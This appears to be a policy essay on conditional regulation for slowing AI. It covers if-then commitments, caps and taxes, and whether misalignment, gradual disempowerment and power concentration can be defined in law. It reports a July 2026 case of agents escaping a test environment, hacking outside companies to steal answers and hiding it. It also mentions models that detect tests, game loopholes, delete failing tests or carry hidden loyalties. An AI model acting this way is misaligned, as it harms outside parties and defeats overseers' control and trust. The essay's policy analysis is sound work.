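# Conditional regulation for slowing AI progress, and the difficulty of writing rules for risks that experts dispute

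## What conditional regulation is, and the argument about it

Conditional regulation is a way of governing a technology whose dangers have not yet appeared and may never appear. Lawmakers write rules in advance that require companies to add protections, slow down or stop if a specified condition is met. Until then, companies carry on much as before. In AI policy, the condition usually concerns what a model can do. A rule might place no limits on chatbots until one can break into a bank's computers without human help, and then forbid its release until the developer has found a way to prevent that.

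Proposals of this kind grew out of a disagreement about timing. Some researchers expect AI systems soon that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, or that could escape human control. Others think such systems are very far off, if they are possible at all. If the sceptics are right, a government that restricts AI heavily today gives up a great deal for no benefit. If they are wrong, a government that waits for proof may not act until after a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which summarises the science for governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Conditional rules are meant to let governments prepare now and leave heavy restrictions until later.

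### The six parts of a conditional rule

A complete conditional rule has six parts. It names a harm to prevent. It has a trigger, which is the measured fact that brings the rule into effect, and a threshold, which is the measured value at which that happens. It has a consequence, which is what the rule then requires, and a release condition, which is what somebody must show before the restriction ends. It also gives some body the authority to decide whether the trigger and the release condition have been met.

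An if-then commitment is a promise to have protection Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay if Y is not in place. A company can make the promise voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one example at length, in which X is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

Some of these weapons are fairly cheap to make and need no especially rare materials, but few people know how to make them, and fewer still both know how and want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone who wanted to make such a weapon. Karnofsky presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing, and notes that other controls, such as those on DNA synthesis, might stop even a well-advised attacker.

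The rule's trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, requires measuring how good the model's advice is. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs some basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run this experiment, so testers use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties or, far more often, written questions about chemistry and biology that are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions would presumably be a poor adviser on the real task, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

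Karnofsky suggests a threshold in two endnotes. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The rule would be triggered if a model gave this person a substantial chance of causing catastrophic damage, "for instance, greater than 10 percent". He leaves open exactly how much damage counts as catastrophic. A drafter who chose 1 percent instead, or an attacker with a biology degree, would have a rule that is triggered by a different model in a different year.

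The consequence is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Both protections are needed, since anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse. A developer who cannot provide both must not deploy or keep the model, which probably means pausing development when early warning signs appear.

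Here the prohibition includes its own release condition, because it lasts only until the safeguards exist. A "red team" of hired attackers tests the safeguards by trying to extract the dangerous advice, and certifies them only if it fails. The research organisation RAND has published guidelines on how much security is needed to stop different kinds of thieves from stealing model weights.

As for the deciding body, in 2024 it was the company itself. Karnofsky hoped that boards of directors and outside auditors would come to check the company's judgement, that industry standards would follow within a year or two, and that regulators would then take over whatever had proved practical. Voluntary promises alone, in Karnofsky's view, would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. (Karnofsky discloses a marriage to the president of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude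 models, and a financial interest through that marriage in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.)

Existing rules are often incomplete. When Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind's safety framework listed safeguards and dangerous capability levels without matching one to the other, so the company would choose the consequence case by case. In the weapons example, the best models of 2024 probably fell short of the tripwire. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a much lower bar than a demonstrated 10 percent chance of success, which suggests that the threshold a drafter writes down may be quite different from the one people can use in practice.

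### The case for such rules

In 2023 the most prominent proposal for slowing AI was a ban on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Supporters of a *conditional pause* argued instead that developers should stop only if a test gave a specified result. In one version, a developer would stop once its model could complete, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the subtasks involved in copying itself and keeping itself running without human help. The developer would resume only after producing enough evidence that the associated risks would not arise. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a related scheme in which several developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. Three arguments of unequal strength support these proposals.

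One argument for conditional regulation is that people who disagree about whether a danger is near may still agree on what to do if it arrives. Someone who expects weapon-building models next year and someone who expects them never to arrive can both sign Karnofsky's commitment. The first would expect to need strong safeguards soon, and the second would expect to pay for some tests. Christopher Painter similarly argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from differing intuitions about the speed of progress, and that a rule tied to test results lets people set those intuitions aside.

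The two sides may agree less than they appear to, though. Each signs because it expects the clause to work in its favour, and one will discover that it was wrong as the trigger approaches. *Retroactive if-then commitments* considers conditions that somebody might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or feigns good behaviour, and observes that models have since met or nearly met them without any pause. This is weak evidence, since nobody made those promises in 2020 and the conditions were chosen with hindsight. It does show how a threshold that sounds alarming in advance can look ordinary by the time a model crosses it.

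Another argument for a conditional rule is that it imposes little burden beyond testing if the danger never comes, whereas a ban on large training runs imposes a burden every day, whether or not it prevents anything. A conditional rule is also easier to pass, since at the outset nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. This seems broadly right, but a company that expects to reach the trigger later has to start building its defences now, which Karnofsky counts as a benefit. Anthropic reported that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for its own next threshold. False alarms would add to the burden, and a drafter who sets the threshold low to be safe will get more of them.

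The argument I would expect to persuade a sceptic of pauses is about evidence, and the events of 2026 have given it more weight.

If a halt starts later, researchers will have more capable models to study, and governments will be more willing to maintain it because they will have seen signs of danger that a layperson can understand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believes that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

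The weak point of conditional regulation is the test that triggers it. A rule that takes effect only when the evidence is best also takes effect only when the danger is close, and it fails completely if the test doesn't trigger it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Supporters of the conditional pause conceded in 2023 that a blanket ban is simpler to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late. They proposed setting the trigger well below the level of capability that anyone fears. This makes the rule safer but causes more false alarms, which weakens the argument for conditional regulation based on cost.

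Institutions also work slowly. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At that speed, few legislatures could debate, draft and pass a law between a warning sign and the danger. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the alternative to waiting for a warning sign "building the brakes", which means creating the option to restrain AI before anyone knows whether the option will be necessary.

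### Calero's objection and the three levers

Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments are poorly suited to some risks. They work best where prevention is possible and the harm would come from a few distinct catastrophes. Risks that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and governments may do better to watch for them and react.

In June 2026, Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* took the doubt further. Calero accepts that conditional regulation could in theory be all that the transition to very powerful AI requires, but sees a problem with rules that name a particular risk, because the risks may be too uncertain to define in law. Experts who worry about advanced AI fear very different things. Some fear a takeover by misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Others fear gradual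 disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, or a concentration of power in a person, company or government that nobody else can check. They also disagree about what would protect against any of these. Calero suggests that a general slowdown could be preferable to "a contested fight about what constitutes safe enough".

Of the six parts, the objection applies to the harm, the consequence and the release condition. In the weapons example, all three withstand it fairly well, because everyone can recognise a biological attack and a red team can try to get past the safeguards. For gradual disempowerment, it is hard even to say what a red team would attack.

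The objection still allows for conditions. Calero wants the slowdown itself to be conditional. It would start when evidence of catastrophic risk, mass unemployment or runaway AI research appears, and would tighten or loosen as the evidence changes. The dispute is over whether a rule has to name a harm and specify protection against it, or can simply regulate the speed of progress.

Calero divides the available policies into three levers. A cap sets a maximum, for example by forbidding any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations. A tax makes the activity more expensive and lets companies decide how much of it is still worth doing. Regulation covers everything else, including prohibitions, licences, liability and duties to disclose information.

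Caps suit harms that jump once a quantity passes some point, and they are easier to monitor because they attach to something physical. Taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses. They let the most valuable uses continue and raise money for adaptation, but they slow progress less as companies become willing to pay more. Under a cap, the government knows how much computing will take place but has to guess at the damage to the industry. A tax gives it a better idea of the economic burden but leaves the amount of computing uncertain. Calero recommends a mixture centred on a cap and a progressive tax on the computing that companies devote to AI research, but remains unsure that a slowdown will ever be desirable.

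The scheme has "fuzzy edges", according to one of its footnotes. Liability can work like a tax. A developer that expects to pay $50 million a year in damages for a product has much the same incentive to withdraw it as it would under a $50 million annual tax, though damages go to the victims and only after the harm. Licensing can work like a cap. If a regulator requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and accepts none for models above a certain size, it has capped model size without announcing a number. An explicit cap still requires some judgement about danger, because somebody has to choose the number and defend it.

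### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

Calero's objection depends on the kind of ignorance involved. A motor insurer does not know which customers will crash this year, but it knows from very long records roughly how many will and what the crashes will cost, and nobody seriously disputes how a collision injures people. A regulator facing this kind of ordinary risk can compare the expected harm with the burden of preventing it and set a speed limit accordingly.

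Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on how to model a problem, what probabilities to assign or how to value the outcomes. The course of AI progress to 2030 is an example. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Past data cannot show which will happen, because part of the dispute is whether the process that produced the data will continue.

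Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that delaying a model by a year would cost $200 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points (200 billion divided by 10 trillion). An expert who thinks it would lower the chance by five points will support the delay, while one who thinks it would lower it by a tenth of a point will consider it a waste. If they were arguing about car crashes, regulators could check past records to see which expert was closer to the truth, but there are no such records for this kind of catastrophe.

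A conditional rule works fairly well when experts dispute the probability of a harm, since both sides can agree to wait for the trigger. It helps less when they dispute how the harm would happen, because every trigger depends on an assumption about how it would. A drafter who chooses a test for weapons advice, for example, assumes that the danger comes through advice. A conditional rule cannot settle a dispute about values. If one person regards a rich society run mostly by machines as a loss and another regards it as a success, a drafter cannot use a measurement to decide which outcome the rule should prevent.

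### July to December 2026

Slowing AI became a live political question in the second half of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The request was conditional, since the signatories wanted tools for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it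 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei's essay of 12 September called for the slowdown itself. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed the call, although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to the accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it may later make sense to write these steps into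 law. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation and again opposed a full pause. Representative Greg Casar replied the same night that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

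## Naming the harm: can misalignment, gradual disempowerment and concentration of power be defined in law?

A drafter has to say what a rule is for before choosing a test or a penalty, and Calero's objection begins with that step. A usable legal definition of a harm lets a company, a regulator and a judge tell which cases it covers. It relies on facts that somebody can observe before the damage occurs, because a conditional rule is supposed to act in advance. It also identifies a person or company able to prevent the harm, because the rule has no effect unless someone has a duty to act.

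Drafters often define AI bans in terms that can't be enforced before the harm occurs. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban any AI that might lead to human extinction, because nobody could prove that a system belonged in that category until the extinction had happened, when it would be too late to enforce the ban. The post recommends banning concrete precursors instead, as nuclear treaties do. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium where a treaty forbids it does not have to prove that a war would have followed. For the disputed AI risks, experts don't agree on what the equivalent precursors are.

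### Weapons and cyberattacks

Help with biological weapons nearly meets every criterion. Nearly every state has renounced these weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, so a drafter need not argue that they are harmful. Testers can examine a model's advice before release, though only with the imperfect substitutes that Karnofsky describes. A single company trained the model, decides who may use it and can add safeguards.

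Experts are willing to put numbers on this danger. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on models, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. Most of the specialists expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests in spring 2025 suggested that they already had. Although the specialists were wrong about the timing, they could state the harm, the route to it and the value of the precautions in terms they all understood.

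Cyberattacks are a little harder to define. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies in which criminals and groups linked to states use AI tools in real operations. But a defender looking for holes in a bank's software runs much the same commands as a thief. Laws against hacking distinguish the two by whether the intruder had permission, which a model often cannot check. A drafter can still make progress by focusing on scale and targets, such as attacks on power grids, and by requiring companies to verify the customers who get the strongest hacking tools.

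Safety engineers have handled comparable problems for decades. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. No such list exists for frontier models, because people use them for almost anything, in settings that nobody planned for. The workshop of 22 experts behind the paper left questions specific to job losses out of scope and concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and some kinds of loss of control, which are roughly the harms that are easy to define in law.

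### Misalignment

Developers train a modern AI system largely by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing down its goals, and the system acquires whatever habits earn the reward. Those habits can differ from what the developer wanted, much as a school that pays its teachers by exam results may get a lot of exam coaching. The difference matters far more in a system that works for hours on its own than in one that only answers trivia questions, because avoiding interruption and hiding rule violations are useful steps towards almost any goal.

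The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 are the best-known example. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand of them searched the systems of the AI company Hugging Face for the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions. The agents wanted a high score and stealing the answers was one way to get it, which explains their behavior without assuming that they hated people.

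Hardly anyone disputes that systems misbehave like this, but people disagree about whether the same tendency could end in a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) regard catastrophic misalignment as highly speculative. They argue that a company would give a system consequential work only after it had proved reliable in less critical settings, so a system that pursued its instructions to absurd extremes would fail long before it had any real power. Those who fear a takeover reply that a capable system could behave well only while people were checking. The July incident doesn't settle the disagreement, because it shows that agents will deceive their supervisors when that helps with a task, but people also discovered the deception.

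A drafter might begin with this:

> A developer may not release a model that pursues goals its developer and users did not intend.

The clause covers far too much. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned good ratings has an unintended goal, and so does a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished. A court could also never observe the fact on which the clause depends, because researchers have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour. And the clause misses a model that faithfully serves a developer who intends harm. Describing conduct works better:

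> A developer may not release a model that, in testing or internal use, has disabled, evaded or misled the people and systems supervising it.

This would have covered the agents in July. It would also cover a security model whose developer had asked it to look for ways around a monitoring system, unless the drafter added an exception for behaviour that testers had requested, and companies would then argue about what the testers had requested. It misses a model that openly pursues the wrong objective and, more seriously, one that behaves well because it has detected the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models also exploit loopholes in the tests more often.

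Still, the developer is an obvious party to hold responsible, and an investigator can find deception of supervisors in a log. A regulator could use a clause on misalignment, even though it would have gaps.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them directly, by voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need people to run them. A government funded by taxes on wages needs citizens who are healthy enough to work, educated enough to be productive and content enough not to strike. It would have much less reason to look after their health, education and contentment if its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits instead.

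Gradual disempowerment could happen through ordinary choices, without anyone planning it or any AI escaping control. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI takes business from a firm that doesn't. A ministry that lets AI draft its decisions works faster than one that waits for officials. People may come to prefer songs made by AI and the company of AI. Each of these changes weakens resistance to the others, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, and voters who no longer produce anything have less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up unable to secure even the resources they need to live. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving misalignment would not prevent it.

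The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but he was far from convinced. He asked when human beings had ever been in control of their civilisation. He expected AI systems to be cheap and widely copied, with many human owners who would check one another. He added that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet is rarely robbed of everything. Defenders of the argument reply that owners who insist on directing their systems will lose to owners who let the systems run. Who is right depends on how competition will work in an economy that has never existed, and no experiment available today could settle it.

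Suppose a drafter tries anyway, and looks for something measurable:

> Once AI systems do more than half of the work in a sector, employers there must keep a person in charge of every important decision.

A clause that treated machines' share of the work as a sign of disempowerment would wrongly cover the mechanisation of farming, one of the great improvements in human life. About 40 percent of American workers were farm workers in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. Machines took over most of the labour, but the families who left the land kept their votes and mostly found other jobs. The clause would miss a loan officer who approves 400 machine recommendations a day without time to read them, because the officer is formally in charge. It would also miss the shift in government revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues consider one of the main dangers, and everything that happens outside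 paid work.

It's also hard to say whom the law should address. Imagine that a city's hospital, newspaper and tax office buy AI systems from three different developers. The systems work, and each buyer has a good reason to buy one and would fall behind without it. If people in the city have less influence ten years later, no developer caused it, and none could have prevented it alone.

Law can deal with harms that have many small causes. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments limited the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without having to trace the damage to particular factories. But chemists had identified the chemicals and could measure the ozone. Nobody has identified a comparably specific cause of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively, requiring human oversight of key decisions and restricting what AI systems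 may own, but they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Anyone drafting a conditional rule would therefore be guessing at both the trigger and the response.

### Concentration of power

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got in and voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

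Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could remove this protection in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that armies and ministries adopt a system that appears neutral but later serves one person. Or a small group could keep for itself a model far ahead of everyone else's in hacking, strategy or weapons design.

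Few experts deny that rulers could abuse AI, but experts disagree about whether the abuse could amount to a coup, and above all about the remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work, which would leave years in which to notice a machine army. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies concentrates power by itself. Someone more worried about home-made viruses will want that restriction, and so may see protection in a licensing law that another expert considers dangerous.

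The broad version of a clause would go something like this:

> Nobody may use AI to gain power that courts, legislatures and voters cannot check.

It wrongly catches intelligence work that a democracy has good reason to keep secret, and perhaps any company whose AI products are so popular that competitors give up. It wrongly misses a president who first persuades a friendly legislature to abolish the checks, and who then breaks no rule. Nor is it much use once a violation has become obvious, because by then the courts no longer have any power over the violator. Older law has a gap here as well. In the United States seditious conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, whereas the whole danger of an AI-enabled coup is that one might be enough. (Other offences, such as insurrection, do not require a partner.)

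A much narrower clause would do better:

> A developer may not train a model to favour one person's instructions secretly.

This describes an act by an identifiable developer, and an auditor could in principle find evidence of it before any coup. It would need an exception for a shop's chatbot that quietly recommends the shop's own brand. It does not cover openly loyal systems, such as a drone force that obeys the head of state because the constitution requires it to. A statute can therefore cover part of the risk, though probably not the largest part.

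Concentration of power poses a further problem because the government writing the statute may itself be the danger, whereas with weapons or misalignment it regulates a danger that comes from somebody else. A licensing system gives the executive branch a list of the most capable models, access to them and the power to stop a rival from building one. American courts also presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, a rule that the Supreme Court applied to the Postal Service in 2019. A ban on what any "person" may do with AI could therefore bind every company in the country but not the Pentagon, unless its drafters explicitly include the government.

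### How far the experts disagree

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025), the largest survey of AI researchers, shows that their risk estimates differ widely and depend heavily on how the question is worded. It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences, and was conducted in late 2023. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. One group gave a median probability of 5 percent that advances in AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10 percent to the same outcome resulting specifically from a human inability to control AI, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The respondents presumably lacked a clear idea of what they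 were estimating.

They agreed somewhat more about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which about 73 percent thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. But this measures how worried they were, and doesn't help a drafter decide what to prohibit.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Of all respondents, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading more might make them worry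 more, or they may not read about the subject because they find it implausible.

Both surveys predate the papers by Kulveit and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, as well as the incidents of 2026, which may have changed minds. The surveys are reasonable evidence of a split over misalignment but weak evidence about the other two risks. Conditional rules handle this kind of split badly because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, experts on catastrophic AI risk dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers within them.

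### What existing texts cover

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (defined partly by training compute) to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone can get in much the same form elsewhere.

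A judge could apply this definition because it leaves so much out. It covers misalignment in the form of evasion of control and crimes committed without oversight. Elsewhere, the law requires companies to report certain cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. Gradual disempowerment falls outside the definition because it has no "single incident". A bloodless coup that damaged no property would fall outside too, and the definition expressly excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

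The omissions fit the advice Newsom had received. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which he had requested, said that powerful AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm and that experts disagree on how likely this is. It recommended acting on evidence from modelling and history as well as on harms already observed. But it did not cover the effects of AI on jobs, and so left out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

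The European Union went further in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists misalignment as one possible source. Concentration of power appears only among the examples that companies should consider when they look for other risks. Gradual disempowerment is not listed separately, though a company could place it under the broad heading of risks to "society as a whole".

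The Code can be broad because a listed risk leads first to an assessment, and a company that assesses the wrong thing has only wasted some time. A ban that carries prison sentences must define what it covers much more exactly.

Of the three texts, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 names disempowerment, and its sponsors have described the systems it covers in more than one way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, covers systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out humanity's disempowerment, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Undermining" is a broad word, since even a newspaper can undermine a government. The launch-day wording quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil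 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* omits it and requires a system to exceed people across most domains. A model as good as most lawyers, doctors and programmers would probably fall under the earlier description but might not fall under the later one.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill as introduced covers a system capable enough to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". That wording describes a deliberate act by one powerful machine. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment that no system plans and nobody carries out, so the bill does not cover it, even though it uses the word "disempowerment". A ban on superintelligence would still slow gradual disempowerment if the process depended on machines that surpass people at most things, but Kulveit and colleagues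 think that step-by-step improvements could be enough.

The bill has a similar gap for concentration of power. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. The ban would cover a model able to overthrow the government, whoever gave the orders. But a model could replace officials who might have disobeyed an unlawful order without having that ability, and so could fall outside the ban.

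Sanders and Casar's bill takes the precursor approach so that the law can act before the harm occurs. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. The list includes the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* adds that the ban extends to any model that can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, and to any that deceives people or tries to escape human oversight. The deception provision resembles the conduct clause on misalignment above, but it isn't limited to deceiving supervisors, so it would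 also cover a model that bluffs at poker.

Schlangen's main criticism is that these traits describe models already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would outlaw them, despite Casar's assurance, reported by Scripps News, that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". A supporter could answer that "greatly accelerate" sets a higher bar, but competent judges could easily disagree about whether a doubling in the rate of progress meets it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason also points out that the word "automate" has no qualifier like "greatly".

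The bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) was still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The approach has still spread to the UK, where ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, would also prohibit superintelligence and monitor and restrict its precursors.

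### Would a vague standard do?

A lawyer may think such precise definitions are unnecessary. Drivers, surgeons and toy makers owe other people reasonable care, and courts apply that standard even though no statute lists everything it requires. To prevent discrimination, Colorado has enacted a duty of care for developers and users of AI systems that make decisions about people. A legislature could require developers to take reasonable care not to cause misalignment, disempowerment or a dangerous concentration of power, and let judges decide what that care involves.

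Judges do have a way of making reasonable care precise. In 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

B < P × L

The formula works quite well for weapons. The specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought that precautions would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths from 1.5 to 0.4 percent, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. If a life is worth $10 million, a common figure in American regulation, the loss is at least $1 trillion, and the precautions are worth about $11 billion a year. Precautions that cost $1 billion a year are clearly reasonable, and would still be just barely reasonable if the specialists had overestimated the benefit tenfold. For gradual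 disempowerment, no one has an estimate of the probability, P, that both Kulveit and Cowen would accept, and they disagree on what to count as the loss, L.

Courts can also require precautions that an industry has not yet adopted. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs did not carry them. So a judge need not wait for AI companies to agree on good practice. But Hand's court was ruling after the storm had sunk the cargo, and it was clear how a radio would have helped.

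This suggests that a vague standard can work only if courts have comparable cases, so that defendants can learn from earlier judgments, and witnesses who broadly agree about what a careful developer does. A victim must also be able to trace an injury to a defendant. Finally, mistakes must be survivable, because a court learns what a standard requires largely by looking at failures. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes this last point against fuzzy definitions of dangerous AI, arguing that the law can live with ambiguity in ordinary crimes because no single error ends civilisation.

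Colorado's duty has most of these things, since American courts have heard discrimination cases for decades and a rejected job applicant can sue, but a duty concerning the disputed risks has few of them. The EU's Code already requires "state of the art" risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. A company that signs the Code can therefore choose a method and defend it, and a regulator who prefers another has no settled practice to cite.

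Criminal law leaves even less room for vague wording. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because it made judges imagine a typical version of a crime and guess how dangerous it was. The justices added that they saw no difficulty in applying a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant had actually done. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a defendant could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly building a system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would surely cite *Johnson*. The government's best answer would be to point to the list of six traits, since a jury can decide whether a particular model hacked a particular computer.

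Because of the same distinction, a vague standard is most likely to work for misalignment, out of the three harms. Every escape or deception that a company has to report adds a real case, and engineers can testify about what would have stopped it. A vague standard could also work for secret loyalties if auditors learn to find them. Gradual disempowerment may never lead to a first case, because nobody would know what to allege or whom to sue.

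## Choosing what sets the rule off

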